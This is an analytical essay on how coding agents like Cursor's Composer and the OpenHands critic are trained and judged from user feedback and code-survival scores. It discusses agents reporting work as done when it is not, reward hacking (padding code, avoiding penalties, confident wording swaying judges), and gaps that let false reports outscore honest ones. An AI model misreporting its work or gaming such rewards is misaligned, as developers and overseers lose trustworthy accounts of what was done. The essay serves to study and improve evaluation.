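The published figures can't settle the question, because fewer complaints could come from better work or from more reassuring messages. Suppose an agent fails at 320 of 1,000 tasks and developers complain about half of the failures. A fall of about 3.13% would reduce the complaints from 160 to 155. Either of these changes would produce it:

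| | Before | Better work | More reassuring messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks | 320 | 310 | 320 |
| Share of failures that draw a complaint | 50% | 50% | 48.4% |
| Complaints | 160 | 155 | 155 |

The rise in persistent edits makes it somewhat more plausible that the agent's work improved, since developers tend to replace code they know is bad. But a developer who wrongly believes the code works will also keep it, so the two measures can be wrong for the same reason. To distinguish the explanations, Cursor could take a random sample of sessions without complaints from each version, run the code, and compare the agent's claims with the results.

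### Longer tasks and rarer feedback

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would become less frequent but "crisper", because users would judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

This seems right for results that a user can easily test, such as a working web page. But someone who has been away for several hours depends more on the agent's report, and Jiang and colleagues found that agents' replies were hardest to use after long stretches of work. Longer tasks also fit poorly with a five-hour training cycle, because Cursor may have replaced the model that started a six-hour task before the user sees the result. The feedback would then concern an older version.

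A single verdict on a long task also reveals little about which step went wrong. *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that tries to use a nonexistent tool once and then makes hundreds of valid calls, so the error hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a hint just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates what the model would probably have done with that hint. It then trains the model to behave that way without the hint. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar method, but their extra information comes from a user's reply instead of a hint written for the purpose. Cursor also applied its own method to coding style and communication. The method could in principle discourage a false claim at the point where the agent makes one, but a person or program would first have to recognise the claim as false.

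### What Cursor has said about later models

Cursor's accounts of its later models emphasise constructed tasks much more than live users' reactions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report*, also from March 2026, describes reinforcement learning in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions. The reward depends on whether the code is correct, concise and well engineered, with additional rewards for things like communication. The report describes no reward based on live users' behaviour.

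Simulated training also had loopholes. Composer 2 began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times used only the terminal instead of its other tools. Cursor watched for such habits and occasionally added rewards to correct them. It also penalised the model for leaving items unfinished on its to-do lists. That should encourage the agent to finish its work, but the agent could also avoid the penalty by not making a list.

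Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5. *Introducing Composer 2.5* does not mention the five-hour cycle. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the training as an updated version of the Composer 2 recipe.

According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the company and SpaceXAI trained the next model on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including interactions between developers and agents. For reinforcement learning, they instead used constructed problems, and engineers specified how to verify each solution. Training on recorded sessions can also teach a model to make unfaithful claims about its work, because the sessions contain the agents' own reports. Yang and colleagues found such a claim in more than a third of the reports they sampled. Cursor does not say whether it removed such reports from the Grok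 4.5 data.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is more ambiguous. It mentions reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals", and the human signals could come from live users, paid raters or both. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, which covers the latest version, describes a longer reinforcement learning run that favoured problems taking many hours. Cursor says the model is better at verifying its own work, but does not mention live feedback.

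Cursor may still be training some models on users' reactions, since none of these accounts rules it out.

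## The OpenHands critic: judging a session by the code that survives

Cursor tracks how many of Composer's edits persist, but it has not published the formula. The makers of OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, have published the formula for a similar measure. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (March 2026), Wang and colleagues trained a *critic*, a small model that reads the record of an agent's work and predicts whether the work succeeded. They judged success by how much of the agent's code was still there when the developer merged the pull request, not by the user's immediate reaction.

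### How a conversation becomes a survival score

One conversation often contains several jobs, so the researchers split each one into *segments*. A segment starts with a user's message and ends when the agent calls its "finish" tool. The average conversation has about four segments.

They then look for the commits that each segment produced. When an agent commits code, the tool it uses prints an identifier, which stays in the record. A program matches these identifiers to the commits in the pull request. If the match is ambiguous, the segment gets no label, because the researchers would rather lose a label than credit the wrong segment. For the rest, the score is

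survival = lines still in the merged change / lines added or modified in the segment's commits

If the agent commits 100 lines and 70 of them are in the merged change, survival is 0.7. If the developer reverts everything, it is 0.

The program counts a line as surviving if the merged change contains the same text in the same file. A developer who moves 100 good lines to another file therefore lowers the score as much as one who deletes them. The formula also gives every line the same weight. If an agent commits a 950-line table of test data and a 50-line fix, and the developer deletes the fix, survival is still 0.95.

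Merge status is a coarser label because every segment linked to a pull request gets the same one. If three segments contributed to a merged request, all three would be labeled as merged, even if the agent's work in the third replaced its work in the second.

| Segment | Lines committed | Lines in the merged change | Survival | Merge label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 70 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Second | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
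| Third | 40 | 40 | 1 | 1 |

The merge label also depends on people, not just the agent. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) draws on 717 agent pull requests that researchers read by hand. It notes that a project may reject a request because of the project's own workflow. Of the merged requests, 15.4% needed a reviewer's explicit involvement.

### Filling the gaps with 24 features

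Only about 4% of the 151,837 segments have a survival score, and 6% have a merge result. To learn from the rest, Wang and colleagues defined 24 features that a reader can judge from the conversation alone.

Thirteen of them describe the agent's conduct, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating a failed action. Two record technical faults, one for those with outside causes and one for those the agent caused. The other nine describe the user's next message, if there is one, including its general tone and whether the user clarified the request, corrected a detail, changed direction, asked the agent to commit the work, worried about its pace or scope, expressed frustration, asked to undo something, or raised another concern.

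OpenAI's o3 model marked these features in every segment, without information about what happened to the code. The researchers then trained the critic, a 4-billion-parameter model, to predict both the features and the outcome. Segments without an outcome train it only on the features. Because one model predicts both, what it learns about skipped tests or misread requests from 150,000 segments can help it predict whether code survives, for which it has only 4,266 training examples.

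The critic's only input is the segment, so it has to predict the user's reaction before it happens. It takes about one second per segment, compared with 17 seconds for o3.

To check whether the features are related to success, the researchers compared success rates with and without each one. The table gives the differences in percentage points. For the real sessions, success means that at least half of the code survived, and for the two benchmarks, it means that the code passed its tests.

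| Feature | Real segments with it | Difference in real sessions | Difference on benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks to undo or remove work | 193 | −13 | – |
| Agent misunderstood the request | 930 | −5 | −16 to −25 |
| User corrects a detail | 1,088 | −3 (not significant) | – |
| User is frustrated | 842 | +1 (not significant) | – |
| Agent tested too little | 3,092 | −1 (not significant) | −14 to −21 |
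| Agent left work incomplete | 1,681 | +1 (not significant) | −21 |
| Agent took risky steps without permission | 966 | +5 | Not significant |

The drop in code survival after a request to undo work is the largest clear effect in the real sessions, but it follows almost by definition, since removed code cannot survive. Frustration made no measurable difference, so a company that used angry messages as its failure label would have marked many segments as failures even though their code survived as often as usual.

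The results for testing and incomplete work are more troubling. Both faults greatly reduce the chance of success on benchmarks, yet in real sessions the code survived about as often with them as without. Unfinished code may survive because the agent completes it in a later segment, which would be harmless. But the survival of untested code suggests that many developers don't check for missing tests before they merge, or don't mind them. o3 may also have mislabeled the features.

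### How well the critic predicts real outcomes

The researchers tested the critics on segments held out from training. The table gives each critic's AUC, which is the same measure as Advani's AUROC. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Outcome to predict | Trained on benchmarks only | Trained on real outcomes | Trained on real outcomes and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request merged | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
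| Code survived | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Critics trained only on benchmarks did no better than guessing. This fits the table of features. Missing tests hardly affect whether real code survives, so learning to look for them does not help a critic much in predicting survival.

The best critic scored 0.69, which makes it useful for comparing many segments but poor for judging a single one. When used for yes-or-no verdicts, it accepted 87% of the successful segments, but 40% of the segments it accepted had failed.

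That critic also used a strict definition of success, counting a segment as successful only if every line survived. The example in which 70 of 100 lines survived would be a failure. A version that counted a segment as successful if at least half of its lines survived scored 0.54, and one that predicted the exact share scored 0.51. Wang and colleagues argue that survival is a better label than merging partly because it gives credit for partial success, but the definition their best critic used gives no such credit.

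OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports a score of 0.69 for the survival label against 0.58 for the merge label. Without the features, though, the two labels scored almost the same, at 0.65 and 0.64. Each critic also predicted its own label, so the scores may partly show that survival is easier to predict. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, gives a fairer comparison because both critics faced the same tests. The survival critic picked a working attempt slightly more often there (73.8% against 72.1%), while the merge critic had a slightly higher AUC (0.64 against 0.62). Survival is the better label in principle, because it can differ between the three segments of one pull request, but its measured advantage is small.

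### Choosing among eight attempts

The 73.8% comes from a test in which the critic chose one of eight attempts at each problem, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. The choice mattered in only 148 of the 500 problems, because in the others all eight attempts succeeded or all eight failed. Choosing at random on those 148 would have found a working attempt 57.9% of the time, so the critic improved on chance by 15.9 points. Over all 500 problems, the improvement was just under five points.

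Some of this gain probably comes from recognising which model produced each attempt. When the critic chose among four attempts drawn from both models, it beat random choice by 14.8 points. When all four came from the same model, it beat random choice by only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus.

The researchers also used the labels to choose training data. When they trained a coding model to imitate 3,673 segments in which all the code had survived, its success rate on SWE-bench rose from 46.6% to 50.4%. Training on the same number of segments chosen by the critic raised it to 47.8%, a gain of only six problems, which could be chance. Randomly chosen segments did not help. Selecting segments by whether their code survived therefore worked better than selecting them by the critic's prediction, though this outcome is known for only a small fraction of segments.

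### When survival gives the wrong answer

Unlike a rule that treats silence as success, code survival does not count a session as a success when a frustrated user leaves without committing anything. The developer also has until the merge to notice a false claim, which raises the probability of discovery (d in the booking example).

The extra time helps only if somebody reviews the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them and recorded human participation in only about 16%. Some maintainers surely read code without leaving a comment. Merging without review has also become less common. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 34% of projects with agent requests merged all of them without review in May 2025, but only 13% did so by February 2026.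 These figures come from outside OpenHands' own users, but they show how easily bad code could get a perfect survival score. In SWE-chat, too, more of the agent's code survived when developers wrote almost none themselves.

The label also covers only the period before the merge, so it misses faults that appear later. Tracking the code for longer would catch some of these faults but would also introduce errors, because developers change code for other reasons too. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed the lines from 2,794 merged pull requests for at least five months. Among the commits that changed agents' code, 35.6% fixed bugs and 38.3% added features or made improvements. Counting every changed line as a failure would therefore penalise the agent when developers extended its code.

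Even the overall comparison with human code depends on the method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), by the same researchers, tries 22 ways of comparing code by Devin, an autonomous agent, with human code across projects. When the analysis treated every line as independent, people modified Devin's code significantly sooner in 15 of the 22 comparisons. When it accounted for the tendency of lines in one project to change together, they did so in only three. OpenHands' test has a similar weakness, because its 1,083 segments with survival scores come from at most 386 conversations. They provide less independent evidence than segments from 1,083 separate conversations would, so small differences between critics may be due to chance.

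Developers also delete good code when their plans change. This seems to be a smaller problem in the OpenHands data. Code from the 3,037 segments after which the user changed direction survived only about one point less often, which is not a significant difference. However, most of these users may have added a requirement instead of dropping one, so some good code could have been deleted without changing the average much.

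Segments without commits are a larger gap because they get no survival score, even when the agent helped. For example, the developer with the web shop might get a correct explanation of the logout problem and fix it by hand. The critic can still rate such a segment, but the researchers tested it only on segments linked to a pull request, so its accuracy on the other 94% is unknown.

The same gap can favor false reports over honest ones. Suppose an agent can't find the logout bug, says so, and commits nothing. Its segment gets no label. Another agent commits a useless change and says the bug is fixed. If the developer believes this and merges the change, survival is 1. A company that trains on segments with perfect survival, as the researchers did in their experiment, would include the second agent's segment but not the first's.

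### Could the critic reward confident wording?

The critic's input includes the agent's closing message along with its actions. If a segment is longer than 64,000 tokens, the software cuts off the beginning and keeps the end. More than a tenth of segments are that long, and in those the input may lack the user's request but will include the agent's account of how the work went. o3's instructions also told it to focus on the agent's last message, and none of the 24 features records whether that message was true.

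The critic could learn to prefer confident reports simply by getting better at predicting which code survives. A developer who reads that all tests pass has less reason to run them, and so is more likely to merge the code. In theory, the survival label still limits the danger, because confident wording can raise the critic's score only if it helps to predict survival.

Wang and colleagues do not test for this, and studies of other judges disagree about the effect of wording. In Advani's experiment, confident rewording alone changed some of the judges' verdicts. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) found no such effect with code. Li randomly decided whether judges saw the agent's final message, and those that saw it did not accept failed repairs more often. The results differ possibly because Li's judges could always read the code, whereas Advani's could not see the database that held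 the answer.

A judge with access to the full record may still fail to check the agent's reply against it. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the records of a simulated support desk and told a model to check every step. The model found all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, and raised no false alarms on 100 clean records. But when Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the reply, the model always caught one of the four and caught the other three in only one of 42 cases combined.

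*Grounded but Not Immune* adds that a false note about the outcome swayed a judge more if it used "definitely" than if it used "might". The note had about half its usual effect when the researchers inserted it as one of the agent's own messages. This evidence is indirect because the note reported an expert's opinion, not the agent's view of its own work.

All of these judges were general models following instructions. Training on outcomes can change a judge's habits considerably, as *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) showed with a 30-billion-parameter model. Before training, the model recognised only 51 of 14,704 failed coding attempts and accepted nearly everything else it gave a verdict on. After training on test results, it recognised 64% of the failures. Training on code survival may correct this bias less well, because an agent's closing message can persuade a developer to keep code but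 can't change a test result.

Researchers could use Advani's method to test whether the OpenHands critic's scores depend on how certain the closing messages sound. They would take segments with known outcomes, rewrite only those messages to sound more or less certain, and score the segments again.

Whether wording affects the critic's score matters more when an agent is working to raise that score. OpenHands' *Critic (Experimental)* describes an optional mode in which the critic rates each finished task. If the predicted chance of success is below 60%, the software sends the agent back to review its work, up to three times by default. The agent may then run the missing tests or just write a more reassuring summary, and if wording affects the score, either could end the loop.

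Wang and colleagues also suggest using the critic as a reward in reinforcement learning, but warn that using its scores alone could lead to reward hacking. The Qwen Team advises against this use in *The Verification Horizon*, arguing that a model of users' wishes is always incomplete and that a stronger agent will learn to exploit what it misses. When the team trained agents to build web pages, a judge that looked only at the code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, so the agents wrote more and more of it. This did not happen with a judge that scored what happened when software clicked through the finished page. The OpenHands critic only reads the record of the work and never runs the code.
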